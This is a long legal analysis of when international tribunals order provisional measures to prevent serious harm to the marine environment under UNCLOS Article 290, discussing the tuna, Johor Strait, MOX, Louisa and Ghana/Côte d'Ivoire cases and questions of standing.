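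The case would be stronger if scientists could show that a particular ecosystem was close to collapse and that the respondent's emissions over those three years would trigger it. The IPCC expects abrupt changes to become more likely as the planet warms, but this does not show that one state's emissions over three years would cause a particular collapse.

### A depleted fish stock

Fishing can also do cumulative harm, but usually far fewer states contribute to it. Suppose decades of overfishing by five states have reduced a stock's breeding adults to 12,000 tonnes. A sixth state announces that it will catch 1,500 tonnes a year. Over a three-year case it would take 4,500 tonnes, equal to more than a third of the adults alive at the start. New fish will replace some of them, but an order against this one state could still decide whether the stock recovers.

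The long history of overfishing strengthens the case for an order against the sixth state, provided that its own catch is large relative to the remaining stock. The other states did most of the damage, as the sixth state might argue, but the court cannot prevent what has already happened, and past damage makes further fishing more dangerous. A catch of 1,500 tonnes would barely matter if the stock were a healthy 400,000 tonnes.

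UNCLOS provides a rough biological measure of serious harm. Under Articles 61 and 119, states are to keep populations of species that depend on or live alongside fished species above levels at which their reproduction may become "seriously threatened". The drafters wrote this for species that fishing affects indirectly, but it would be strange to consider the harm less serious when fishing threatens the reproduction of the target species itself.

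### Traces of radioactivity

A nuclear plant releases treated water into a shared sea, and a neighbour's instruments detect the radioactivity two hundred kilometres away. It adds a tiny fraction to natural background radiation, and biologists have found no effect on any organism. The neighbour is alarmed, and shoppers stop buying its fish.

Modern instruments can detect radioactivity far below the levels that injure animals, so detection proves very little about harm. The fishermen's losses might support an argument that the discharge is pollution, since Article 1 mentions hindrance to fishing. But if the shoppers who avoid the fish are wrong about the danger, those losses don't show that the sea has been harmed. The long life of some radioactive substances doesn't settle the matter either. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, which makes a release practically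 irreversible, but a harmless concentration is not serious harm just because it lasts.

The neighbour would have a better case if it could show that the substances build up in sediment or the food chain to levels that injure marine life. It would also have to show that the discharges expected before judgment would make a material difference. In 2003, Ireland failed to persuade arbitrators that discharges from Britain's MOX nuclear fuel plant met the threshold of serious harm.

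### An unlikely oil blowout

A blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil from a well, could ruin a coast for twenty years. The harm would certainly be serious, but it probably won't happen. If a state has licensed ten wells for the three years a case will last, and records from similar wells suggest one major blowout per 5,000 wells, the chance of a major blowout before judgment is about one in 500.

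If a court applied the measure of risk from the climate opinion, the severity of a blowout would partly make up for its low probability. But ITLOS used that measure to decide how careful a state must be, and requiring care is easier to justify than stopping the work. In 499 cases out of 500, a ban on drilling would prevent no blowout and would delay the respondent by three years. The precautionary approach, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction, does not obviously help the applicant either, because the odds of a blowout are fairly well known and low. The approach has more force if the wells are deeper or the water colder than in any previous drilling, because the industry's records are then a poor guide to the real danger.

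The Sea Lion case gives no guidance on these odds because it failed on jurisdiction. A court could also order measures short of a ban, such as requiring the respondent to keep well-capping equipment nearby or to avoid drilling while seabirds are breeding. These precautions cost much less than a three-year delay, so a much smaller risk can justify them.

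## Orders made when harm was possible but unproved

A court can estimate the odds of a blowout from the oil industry's records, but many other activities have no such records, and each side's scientists give the judges a different answer. ITLOS faced this problem in disputes over a tuna fishery in 1999 and land reclamation beside a narrow strait in 2003. Both times it ordered provisional measures without deciding whose scientists were right.

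### Experimental fishing in a depleted stock

Southern bluefin tuna migrate between national waters and the high seas, so no state can conserve them alone. In 1989 Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed to catch no more than 11,750 tonnes a year between them, as Shearer recounted in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer* (1999). Japan could take 6,065 tonnes, Australia 5,265 and New Zealand 420. In 1993 the three states signed a treaty that set up a commission to manage the stock, which could change the limits only by unanimous decision. Japan believed the stock was recovering and wanted a higher total. Australia and New Zealand disagreed, so the 1989 limits stayed in place.

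Japan then fished beyond its allocation under what it called an experimental fishing programme. It ran a pilot in 1998 and planned a programme for each year from 1999 to 2001, arguing that it needed the data to judge how well the stock could recover. Laing gave the additional catch as 2,000 fish a year, but he probably meant tonnes. Vukas (1999), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas*, estimated that Japan would catch about 100 tonnes in the last four days of the 1999 programme. An extra 2,000 tonnes would have raised Japan's catch by a third and the three states' total by about 17%.

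According to ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), Australia, New Zealand and Japan all accepted that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history. They disagreed about whether it had begun to recover and how Japan's experimental fishing would affect it. Australia and New Zealand said the extra catch could endanger the stock's existence, and called a fisheries scientist to testify. Japan said the experiment posed no further threat. Judge Laing noted that eminent scientists held "diametrically opposed opinions" on several critical issues, including how many young fish were joining the stock and how many juveniles were dying.

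The judges made their order 28 days after receiving the requests. They admitted they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but found that the parties should act "with prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock.

ITLOS voted 18 to 4 to order all three states to keep their annual catches within the limits they had last agreed, unless they agreed on new ones. Japan's experimental catch in 1999 was to count towards its allocations for 1999 and 2000. The judges also voted 20 to 2 to bar any further experimental fishing unless the other two states consented or the fish counted towards the national allocation. The applicants had wanted limits on Japan alone and an immediate end to the experiment. Japan had promised to finish that year's programme by 31 August, four days after the order, and the judges let it do so. The measures lapsed in 2000, when the arbitrators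 found that they had no jurisdiction.

### The grounds for the tuna order

ITLOS relied on both grounds in Article 290. It wanted measures "to preserve the rights of the parties and to avert further deterioration" of the tuna stock. Mensah, who presided over the case, later wrote that neither side had raised the environmental ground and that ITLOS had considered it on its own initiative.

The judges had to connect the tuna with the marine environment to apply the environmental ground to a fishery. They did so in one sentence, holding that conserving fish and other marine life "is an element in the protection and preservation of the marine environment". Otherwise, a respondent could have argued that the environmental ground covers pollution and that overfishing falls under the treaty's separate fisheries rules.

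The measures do not mention the environment, and the judges did not need to separate the preservation of the parties' rights from the prevention of serious environmental harm, since limiting Japan's catch served both. Three judges who supported the order nevertheless explained the role of the environmental ground differently. Laing thought that serious harm to the marine environment was perhaps the crucial criterion in the order, but this made him uneasy, because scientists might disagree about such harm and he wanted the preservation of rights to remain the "main engine" of provisional measures in cases about marine life. Treves used the environmental ground to decide how serious a danger to the applicants' rights had to be. Shearer thought that environmental considerations alone might have justified measures in this case.

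The order is therefore strong authority that the environmental ground covers fish, but weak authority that a court may use the ground when no right is in danger.

### Land reclamation in the Straits of Johor

The Straits of Johor separate Singapore from Malaysia. In 2003 Singapore was reclaiming land at Tuas, near the western end, and around the island of Pulau Tekong in the east. Malaysia began arbitration in July and asked ITLOS in September to suspend the work near the maritime boundary.

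*Separate Opinion of Judge Chandrasekhara Rao* (2003) set out the evidence on both sides. Malaysia submitted four technical reports and argued that the reclamation works were changing currents and sediment movement, would erode its coast, and threatened navigation and the jetties at one of its naval bases. Singapore called the reports speculative because they relied largely on desk studies and computer models. It said that Malaysia had not collected enough field data or shown that the reclamation caused the changes it complained of. Singapore also pointed out that work at Pulau Tekong had begun almost three years earlier, and said that Malaysia had known how the reclamation was progressing for almost two years.

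ITLOS ruled on the request under Article 290, paragraph 5, on 8 October 2003, and the arbitral tribunal was due to be in place by the next day. Singapore argued that measures were unnecessary for such a short period. The judges answered that nothing in Article 290 limits their measures to the period before the arbitrators take office, according to ITLOS's press release summarising the decision, *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003).

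The judges refused to order any measures at Tuas. Malaysia claimed a small area of sea there, known as Point 20, which Singapore had turned into land 23 months earlier. The judges found that Malaysia had shown neither urgency nor a risk of irreversible damage to its rights there while the arbitrators considered the case.

At Pulau Tekong, Malaysia was most worried about Area D, a section Singapore had yet to fill. The two governments had already agreed to pay for a joint study, and Singapore promised at the hearing to take no irreversible steps to build a stone wall around the area until the study was complete. The judges could not rule out that the works would have adverse effects on the marine environment. They again cited "prudence and caution", this time as a reason for the two states to share information and assess the effects together.

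The unanimous order required Malaysia and Singapore to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects of the reclamation within a year, propose remedies for any damage, and report on Area D as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the governments had to exchange information regularly and consult on temporary measures for Area D, which might include suspending the work.

In a separate paragraph, ITLOS directed Singapore to reclaim land without risking "serious harm to the marine environment" or "irreparable prejudice to the rights of Malaysia", and to pay particular attention to the experts' reports. The judges thus relied on both grounds and, unlike in the tuna case, wrote both into the measures. If the experts had found that filling Area D would destroy a seagrass bed without affecting any Malaysian right, Singapore would still have had to change its plans. But Malaysia had also claimed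 a right to the preservation of its own marine environment, so the judges did not have to decide whether the environmental ground would have been enough on its own.

The order placed little burden on Singapore. In *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal*, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed a ruling that matched the government's own offers and let all the works continue. Some of the judges wondered whether the measures were necessary. Nelson (2003), the President of ITLOS, acknowledged a possible objection that Singapore's assurances already covered the measures and that a court should not presume bad faith. Anderson (2003) described the direction to Singapore as a standard for carrying out the work and doubted that such guidance needed to be binding or so detailed.

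Two other judges thought the order too weak. Cot (2003), in *Opinion individuelle de M. le juge Cot*, would have suspended the filling of Area D until the study was finished. Singapore said that its works were reversible, though at great expense. Cot disagreed, because the fill had to be solid enough to support tall buildings and so could not simply be dredged out again. A delay would cost Singapore money, but damages could repay that, and Singapore had not told the judges how much it would lose. Lucky (2003), in *Opinion individuelle de M. le juge Lucky*, also wanted a suspension, until a joint body reported, within three months, on the danger to the environment and navigation.

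Cot's argument is persuasive up to a point, because a short suspension in one area would have preserved an option that filling the area would remove. The majority may have thought a suspension unnecessary, since Singapore had promised not to build the permanent wall. But that promise did not clearly rule out putting fill into Area D, and the order left the two governments to agree on how much of that work could continue. Cot saw this uncertainty and voted for the order because he trusted both governments to carry it out in good faith.

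### How much proof the judges required

The applicant did not have to prove in either case that serious harm would probably occur. Chandrasekhara Rao asked whether irreparable prejudice or serious harm "might occur" before the arbitrators could deal with the matter, and Anderson agreed with his analysis. Cot looked for a possibility or probability of harm, and found it in the east of the strait but not in the west.

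Lucky stated a much stricter test. He thought that an applicant had to establish a very high probability of serious harm, and that conjecture and projections were not enough. Yet he was satisfied with the evidence about Pulau Tekong, which he said pointed to a possibility of serious environmental damage. Malaysia's reports consisted largely of projections, so his conclusion fits the lower standard better than the one he proposed.

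The lower standard still requires evidence. If a bare possibility of harm were enough, Malaysia would have obtained an order at Tuas too, since nobody can prove that a large construction project in the sea will do no damage. An applicant has to give the judges a reason, based on the facts of the case, to take the danger seriously. The judges can then act without first settling the scientific argument.

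The evidence of harm was stronger in the tuna case. Everyone accepted that the stock was in a dangerous condition, and the scientists disagreed only about its recovery and the effect of catching more. In the Straits of Johor case, the two governments disagreed about whether the reclamation had caused any damage. ITLOS imposed less on Singapore than on Japan. Japan could not catch fish beyond its allocation, while Singapore could keep building as long as it cooperated with the study and avoided serious harm. These orders are consistent with a rule that weaker evidence justifies only milder measures. The judges did not state such a rule, but it would be a sensible one.

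The consequences of a wrong decision also matter. If ITLOS was wrong to restrain Japan, many of the fish it left in the sea would still be there to catch later, whereas wrongly allowing the experiment to continue might have removed thousands more tonnes from a stock at its lowest recorded level. Japan said that its experiment would provide the information needed to resolve the scientific dispute, so restraining it risked losing that information. The order reduced this risk by letting Japan continue its research within its normal allocation.

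Vukas raised the most serious objection to the tuna order, which was about timing. He expected the arbitrators to be in office before the end of 1999, and the year's experiment would finish within days. He was not convinced that the next few months would decide whether the stock survived. He also doubted that Australia and New Zealand believed there was an emergency, because they had not offered to reduce their own regular catches.

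The last point is weaker than it looks, because a stock may be able to withstand a catch of 11,750 tonnes a year but not one of 13,750. If so, a state can consistently fish its full allocation and object when another state exceeds its own. The argument about timing is harder to answer. Treves conceded that a collapse before the arbitrators could act was uncertain and unlikely. He considered the matter urgent because the decline towards a collapse had to be stopped, and thought each further step in that decline could count as serious harm because the steps added up. Laing also held that the harmful activity had to be imminent, not necessarily the harm.

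These answers explain why ITLOS had to act on the commercial fishing that was due to continue for the rest of 1999. ITLOS could reduce what Japan caught in those months by counting the experimental catch towards Japan's allocation, and the arbitrators might have been too late to do so. The answers do not explain why ITLOS had to restrict the experiment planned for 2000. The arbitrators could probably have dealt with that themselves, so Vukas seems to have been right about that part of the order.

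A low standard of proof makes it more likely that a court will restrain a state that is doing nothing wrong. To protect such a state, Lucky suggested that the applicant could promise to compensate the respondent if the court granted measures and later withdrew them after deciding the merits. Some national courts require this, although Lucky knew of no precedent in international law. Such a promise would be fair to a state like Singapore, whose neighbour also stood to gain from a suspension. But it could deter a state from asking for an order to protect a distant part of the ocean, because the state would risk a large bill with no prospect of benefiting.

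### Whether this was the precautionary principle

Australia and New Zealand argued that the precautionary principle was part of general international law, and Japan denied it. ITLOS did not rule on the question, and the word "precautionary" does not appear in its reasoning. Kuran and Gülçür (2019) nevertheless concluded in *The Jurisdiction to Prescribe Provisional Measures by the International Tribunal* that ITLOS had applied the principle implicitly.

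The judges who wrote separate opinions were more careful. Laing said ITLOS had adopted a precautionary approach, and preferred "approach" to "principle" because it left more flexibility. He could not tell from the arguments in the case whether a binding principle existed. Shearer also thought the measures rightly rested on a precautionary approach, but doubted that the principle could by itself require action. He cited the scholar Francisco Orrego Vicuña, who had pointed out that uncertainty is normal in fisheries management and that applying the principle straightforwardly would make all fishing impossible.

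Treves thought the judges did not need a rule of customary law, because caution is part of the idea of provisional measures, which Italian lawyers call *misure cautelari*. He criticised the judges for asking only the parties to be cautious in the order. He thought the judges also had to be cautious when deciding whether the case was urgent, and could find urgency only on that basis. He regretted that they had not said so.

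Whether precaution is called an "approach" or a "principle" affects who bears the burden of proof. As Laing explained, supporters of precaution often want to shift that burden to the state responsible for the activity. Japan would then have had to prove that its experiment was safe, and Singapore that its reclamation would do no serious damage. ITLOS did not shift the burden in either case. It refused measures at Tuas because Malaysia had not met its burden. The applicant therefore still had to prove its case, although the burden was light, and "approach" describes this better than "principle".

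Treves' explanation has the advantage of not relying on a customary rule whose status is unsettled. But a court cannot decide by caution alone, because an unnecessary order can also cause harm that a judgment will not repair. A cautious judge might be as hesitant to stop a fishing programme as to let it continue. The environmental ground helps with this choice because under it the court may act to prevent serious harm to the sea, even if the order burdens the respondent.

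Singapore argued in 2003 that precaution does not apply where studies show that no serious harm is foreseeable. That is reasonable if the studies cover the whole area at risk, but Lucky noted that Singapore had studied only its own side of the strait. The joint study was to cover what Singapore's studies had left out. The experts found that the works had caused some damage, including pollution of Malaysian coastal waters. The two governments settled the case on 26 April 2005 and left their disagreement over Point 20 to diplomacy.

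## Requests refused because serious and imminent harm was not shown

In 2001, ITLOS refused Ireland's request to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, although the plant was due to open in 17 days. Arbitrators refused Ireland again in 2003. ITLOS refused a request from Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2010 over a ship that Spain was holding in port, and in 2015 one of its chambers refused Côte d'Ivoire's request to shut down Ghana's offshore oil work. All three applicants had warned of damage to the sea. The judges gave different reasons for refusing, some much better than others.

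### A plant about to open

The plant, at Sellafield on the coast of north-west England, belonged to British Nuclear Fuels, a government-owned company. It was to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium, most of it from THORP, a plant on the same site that reprocessed spent reactor fuel. Making MOX is a dry process, but cleaning the building would send small amounts of radioactive liquid into the sea.

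Britain authorised the MOX plant on 3 October 2001 and planned to start it around 20 December. According to ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), Ireland claimed that Britain had broken UNCLOS by failing to prevent pollution, relying on an inadequate environmental statement from 1993, refusing to share information and neglecting the risk of a terrorist attack. Ireland asked the judges to suspend the authorisation and halt all shipments of radioactive material connected with the plant.

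Ireland argued that once plutonium entered the plant, some discharges would follow, with irreversible consequences. It considered the opening itself nearly irreversible, because stopping the supply of plutonium would not return the plant to its earlier state. It also argued that the precautionary principle required Britain to prove that no harm would follow. Britain replied that the risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small". Its Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, quoted an Environment Agency estimate that the plant's discharges would cause less than a millionth of the radiation dose from natural sources, according to the hearing transcript, ITLOS's *The Mox Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001).

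In its decision of 3 December, ITLOS asked whether anyone was likely to take action "causing serious harm to the marine environment" before the arbitrators were in place. It thus applied the requirement of urgency directly to the environmental ground, which it has not always done. It found that the situation was not urgent enough to require the measures Ireland wanted "in the short period" before the arbitrators took over, and gave no further explanation.

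ITLOS refused Ireland's request even though the plant was almost certain to open, as Ireland feared, before the arbitrators took office in February 2002. The judges must have thought that about two months of operation would do no serious harm, or that Britain could reverse its effects, but they did not say which. In the *Joint Declaration of Judges Caminos, Yamamoto, Park, Akl, Marsit, Eiriksson and Jesus* (2001), seven of them wrote that the two sides agreed on almost none of the science, and that ITLOS might therefore have been expected to preserve the existing situation, as it had in the tuna case. They did not want to do so, partly because Britain had said that opening the plant was not irreversible, though it had admitted that decommissioning the plant would be technically and financially difficult.

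Anderson (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, would have gone further and held that Ireland had not shown serious harm. He relied on the small scale of the discharges and the plant's distance of over 100 miles from Ireland. The distance is a good reason to reject the claim that Irish waters were in danger, but it has no bearing on harm to the sea beside the plant, which the environmental ground also covers.

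The 2001 reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Johor order, in which ITLOS held that the imminent formation of the arbitral tribunal did not limit its measures. The facts may explain some of the difference. Singapore's filling of Area D could have been hard to undo, while each week of discharges at Sellafield would add only a little to what was already in the water. A state that complains of gradual pollution will usually lose under paragraph 5 of Article 290, because only a few weeks of that pollution fall within the relevant period.

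ITLOS still unanimously ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to begin consultations at once, exchange information about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea, monitor the risks, and devise measures to prevent pollution where appropriate. The judges relied on their power to preserve the parties' rights, which they held include rights arising from the duty to cooperate. Both states had to report by 17 December, three days before the plant's planned opening.

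Ireland chose Alberto Székely as a judge for this case. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely*, Székely (2001) asked what sense it made to hurry consultations if the plant's opening was not urgent. He also found it strange that ITLOS had ordered measures against pollution that it apparently did not expect. But the two parts of the order are easier to reconcile than he thought. Consultation places little burden on a government, and a doubt too slight to justify closing a plant can still justify requiring its owner to explain how it works.

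### Discharges too small to count as serious

Mensah (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah*, had agreed that Ireland's request failed under paragraph 5, and he then presided over the arbitral tribunal that took on the case. In June 2003 the arbitrators suspended the main proceedings because the European Court of Justice might have exclusive jurisdiction over the dispute, and told both states they could ask for provisional measures in the meantime. Ireland did so on 16 June. It wanted Britain to release no liquid waste from the MOX plant and to keep THORP's discharges at or below their 2002 levels. It also asked for more information and cooperation, and for an assurance that Britain would not undermine any environmental assessment the arbitrators might order.

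This request fell under paragraph 1, so the arbitrators had to consider the whole period until the final decision, and nobody could now say when that would be. They therefore could not refuse the request on the ground that little would happen in a few weeks. They also had far more written evidence than ITLOS had seen.

On 24 June 2003, the tribunal in *The MOX Plant Case* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2003) refused Ireland's request for provisional measures. It held that a court can order such measures to prevent harm to the marine environment only if the actual or likely harm is serious, and that Ireland had not shown that the MOX plant would do serious harm before the case ended.

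Ireland had argued that the discharges were serious because they were radioactive and would last. The arbitrators accepted that the waste contained small quantities of substances such as caesium-137 and plutonium-241, and described their half-lives as extremely long. In fact the half-life of caesium-137 is about 30 years and that of plutonium-241 about 14, though plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, which lasts for centuries. Ireland's Attorney General had also accepted, when opening the case, that the level of discharges was "not of a significant magnitude", which made it hard for Ireland to prove that the harm was serious.

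Ireland's better argument was that the MOX plant would lead to more reprocessing at THORP, so the resulting discharges should count as well. The arbitrators rejected it on the facts, because Britain had told them there were no current proposals for new reprocessing contracts at THORP.

The arbitrators first asked only whether the harm to the marine environment would be serious, and then whether there was an urgent risk of irreparable harm to Ireland's rights. This is good support for treating the environmental ground as independent, although Ireland failed both tests, so the difference between them did not affect the result.

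The arbitrators left the ITLOS order on cooperation in force. They found that cooperation had improved since 2001 but had not always been as timely or effective as it could have been, and they recommended that the two governments review their arrangements. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken European law by taking the dispute to outside arbitrators, and Ireland later withdrew its claim before anyone had decided the merits.

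### Promises instead of orders

Ireland got part of what it wanted in 2001 without an order. Britain told ITLOS that opening the plant would cause no additional sea transport of radioactive material to or from Sellafield. It also said it would export no MOX fuel until the summer of 2002, and later clarified that "summer" meant October. ITLOS recorded these assurances, and the seven judges gave them as a reason for not ordering the transports to stop. Even Székely credited Ireland's case with making Britain yield on this point.

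In the *M/V Louisa* case, ITLOS relied only on Spain's assurances in responding to the alleged danger to the sea. Spain had been holding the ship at El Puerto de Santa María, on the Bay of Cadiz, since 2006, in a criminal investigation into damage to Spain's historical heritage and illegal possession of weapons. According to ITLOS's *The M/V “Louisa” Case* (2010), Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where the ship was registered, sought its return and argued, among other things, that leaving it in dock for much longer was a "definite threat to the environment". Spain answered that the port authorities were monitoring the ship continuously, especially the fuel on board and the oil in its pipes, and had an up-to-date plan for accidents in the port and the bay.

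ITLOS refused the request in the M/V Louisa case by 17 votes to 4 on 23 December 2010, because the majority found no real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to the parties' rights. The four dissenting judges did not want to release the ship either, but thought that ITLOS lacked jurisdiction even at first sight. The majority recorded Spain's assurances and said that both states should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. This remark appears only in the order's reasoning, and ITLOS prescribed no measures. International Law Observer's *Response to the Request for Provisional Measures in the M/V Louisa Case* (2010), a blog post from the same day, called the order "pretty insipid".

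The judges considered harm to the sea even after finding the parties' rights safe, which suggests that they did not think the environmental ground depended on those rights. But they never said whether a leak would be serious or how soon it might happen. The request made this harder to assess, because Saint Vincent wanted the whole ship released, while pumping out the fuel would have dealt with the danger.

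A state's promise can bind it in law. In 1974 the ICJ held that France had bound itself by announcing publicly that it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests, and closed the cases that Australia and New Zealand had brought. It is less clear whether an assurance that ITLOS places on record binds a state in the same way. Even if it does, the state chooses the wording and does not have the duty to report on compliance that it would have under an order.

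Judges therefore need to look closely at what the state has undertaken to do. Britain's assurance about exports named an activity and a date well after the arbitrators were likely to take office. Spain mostly described what its port officials were already doing. That was probably enough for a ship under constant watch in a commercial dock, but it would be a weak assurance against a graver danger.

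Bankes made a similar complaint about the order on the two Italian marines. ITLOS mentioned the opinion of India's counsel that the criminal case was unlikely to resume soon, and immediately afterwards recorded "assurances and undertakings" by both parties. Bankes thought that counsel's statement fell far short of an assurance or an undertaking. The Seabed Disputes Chamber was stricter in July 2026, when it found the Authority's assurances to NORI too general.

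An applicant may also have reasons to want more than a promise. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's transcript of the 2003 hearing, the arbitrator Arthur Watts asked Ireland why it could not accept the assurances in Britain's letter of 13 June. Britain had written that it had no current proposals for new contracts at THORP, and that it would authorise no further reprocessing there without a consultation to which it would invite Ireland. Britain could therefore still authorise more reprocessing after the consultation, even if Ireland objected. The arbitrators nevertheless relied on the letter when they found no clear sign of additional discharges.

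### Damage from stopping the work

Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire disagreed about their maritime boundary, and companies with licences from Ghana were developing oil fields in the disputed area. The two states moved their case from an Annex VII tribunal to a five-judge special chamber of ITLOS, as *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary between Ghana and Côte d’Ivoire* (2024) recounts. In February 2015 Côte d'Ivoire asked the chamber to order Ghana to suspend all oil exploration and production in the area. The largest project, TEN, was more than half finished. Its developers had already drilled all ten wells they needed to start production, according to Petroleum Review's *ITLOS rejects Côte d’Ivoire’s request for suspension of E&P in disputed zone*.

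On 25 April 2015, the chamber found that Côte d'Ivoire had not produced enough evidence that Ghana's activities created an imminent risk of serious harm to the marine environment. According to the press release on the order, ITLOS (2015), the judges also thought that suspending all the work, including work on existing wells, would place an undue burden on Ghana and could itself harm the marine environment, in particular because equipment would deteriorate. Salt water corrodes the steel lining of an offshore well and the valves on top of it, so oil or gas may eventually leak if crews are not there to inspect and maintain them.

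The chamber required less proof that a suspension would cause harm than it did for the danger Côte d'Ivoire had described. It accepted that a suspension "could" cause harm without estimating how likely a leak was or how long the equipment would last. This was partly justified, because a court should be especially wary of causing damage by its own order. But the argument only rules out a suspension that also stops maintenance. The chamber could have kept the wells out of production while letting crews stay to maintain them. Ghana's financial loss was probably the weightier reason for not doing so.

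Côte d'Ivoire did obtain a ban on new drilling, which the chamber ordered to preserve the country's rights. If the area turned out to belong to Côte d'Ivoire, each new well would have permanently altered a seabed over which it had exclusive rights, and money could not fully make up for that. A well could do irreparable damage to a right without doing serious harm to the environment, and in this case the rights ground was easier to use. Mensah, one of the five judges, thought the ban took "due account of the interests and rights of both parties", according to The Business Analyst's *…As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015).

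The chamber relied on the environmental ground to order two milder measures. Ghana had to monitor its activities in the disputed area strictly and continuously to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and both states had to take all necessary steps to prevent such harm. The judges imposed these duties even though they had found too little evidence of an imminent risk. As in the Straits of Johor case, they seem to have accepted weak evidence for measures that placed little burden on the respondent. In 2010, ITLOS had accepted Spain's assurance that it would do roughly what the chamber ordered Ghana to do.

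### Whether the judges asked for too much proof

Székely's main complaint about the 2001 order was that ITLOS had given Britain the benefit of the doubt by accepting its statements about the risk without any evidence. He thought that if neither side's evidence had convinced the judges, precaution should have led them to suspend the opening. His complaint points to a real difficulty, because a court cannot use the environmental ground to prevent future damage if applicants have to prove the damage beforehand.

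Székely overstated how little evidence Britain had produced. Britain had cited the Environment Agency's estimate, and Anderson pointed to a favourable opinion that the European Commission had issued after independent experts reviewed the plant. The estimate was evidence, though imperfect, since a comparison with natural background radiation usually concerns the dose to people rather than to marine life.

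He also criticised the judges for considering the MOX plant in isolation from the rest of Sellafield, which had a record of accidents and had been faulted by Britain's nuclear inspectors for lacking a proper safety culture. That record is a good reason to distrust assurances that the operator would run the new plant carefully. But it does not make the plant's routine discharges any larger, and keeping the plant shut would not have removed Sellafield's existing pollution.

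An applicant that relies on the environmental ground must show that serious harm is imminent, but it need not show that the damage will be irreparable or, if the ground is independent, that the applicant itself will suffer any of it. The arbitrators refused Ireland's request in 2003 because the expected discharges were small, and their size was clearly relevant because Article 290 refers to "serious" harm. The criticism therefore has little force against the 2003 decision.

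It has more force for accidents and attacks. At the 2001 hearing, ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Ireland argued that a working plant would greatly magnify the danger of a radioactive release from an industrial accident or a terrorist attack. ITLOS noted Britain's reply that the security risks were negligible, but did not assess it. In 2003 Ireland asked only for the results of Britain's reviews of the threat and for help with emergency planning, not for the plant to close because of the threat. So neither set of judges considered whether a small chance of a very large release could justify an order, a question that low estimates of routine discharges do not answer.

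*Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* contains the best reply to Székely's argument. Wolfrum wrote that if precaution worked as Ireland wanted, an applicant would automatically obtain measures whenever it argued with some plausibility that the marine environment was at serious risk. Provisional measures cannot work like that, because the judges must also consider the rights of the other side, which may have done nothing wrong.

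Wolfrum also thought that ITLOS could not evaluate the two sides' documents without anticipating the judgment on the merits. He distinguished the tuna case because the parties there had agreed that the stock was at its lowest level. His view goes too far, because if judges followed it, a government could defeat almost any request by disputing the science. Judges evidently can weigh the evidence provisionally and leave the merits open, as the arbitrators did in 2003 and the special chamber did in 2015.

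But his concern for the respondent is sound. Britain warned the arbitrators in 2003 that some of Ireland's measures would in effect shut the MOX plant for months, which would seriously harm Britain and the plant's operator if Ireland's claims then failed. Provisional measures can also burden a state that was in the right, as they did Ghana. In its final judgment of 23 September 2017, the special chamber drew the boundary close to the line that Ghana had argued for, left the TEN fields on Ghana's side, and found that Ghana had not violated Côte d'Ivoire's rights. By then the ban on new drilling had been in force for 29 months. If the chamber had granted the full suspension, the whole TEN project would have stood idle for the same period.

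## Who may ask, and which court may answer

Judges refused most of what Ireland and Côte d'Ivoire asked for, but they did consider whether the sea was in danger. ITLOS did not reach that question in November 2026, when it refused Argentina's request to stop the Sea Lion oil project near the Falkland Islands. The environmental ground protects something all states share, but a court can use it only if a party to a dispute asks and the court has jurisdiction over that dispute. The party also needs standing, a legally recognised interest in complaining about the breach, although having standing does not give the court jurisdiction.

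### Duties owed to all the parties

International courts long heard complaints almost only from the state that had been wronged. In 1966 the ICJ dismissed, by the President's casting vote, Ethiopia and Liberia's case against South Africa over its rule of South West Africa, now Namibia, because neither had a legal right of its own at stake. Four years later, in *Barcelona Traction*, the ICJ accepted that states owe some obligations, such as the ban on genocide, to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all". An obligation *erga omnes partes* is one that each party to a treaty owes to all the other parties together, so any of them may complain of a breach.

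The Seabed Disputes Chamber applied this idea to the sea in an advisory opinion of 1 February 2011. The International Seabed Authority's council had asked what obligations a state has when it sponsors a company to mine the international seabed, a question that Nauru, NORI's sponsor, first raised. The Chamber wrote that each party to UNCLOS "may also be entitled" to claim compensation for damage, because the obligations to preserve the environment of the high seas and the international seabed are *erga omnes* (owed to the international community as a whole). It relied on Article 48 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under that article, an uninjured state can demand that a breach stop, but it can claim reparation only for the benefit of those who suffered.

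The passage is short and cautious. The Chamber was listing possible claimants, not deciding a dispute, and it mentioned only the waters and seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where no coastal state can complain. But compensation is the hardest remedy to justify for a state that has lost nothing. If any party can claim it, any party should also be able to ask for the damage to stop.

The ICJ applied the idea in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. In November 2019 The Gambia, a West African state, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia claimed no injury of its own. Myanmar argued that only a specially affected state could bring a claim, and that this state was Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled. But Bangladesh had joined the convention on terms that would have let Myanmar block any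 case Bangladesh brought.

On 23 January 2020 the ICJ unanimously ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, preserve evidence and report regularly on its compliance. The judges held that all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may hold another to its duties. The ICJ confirmed this by 15 votes to 1 in 2022, when it rejected Myanmar's objections to the case.

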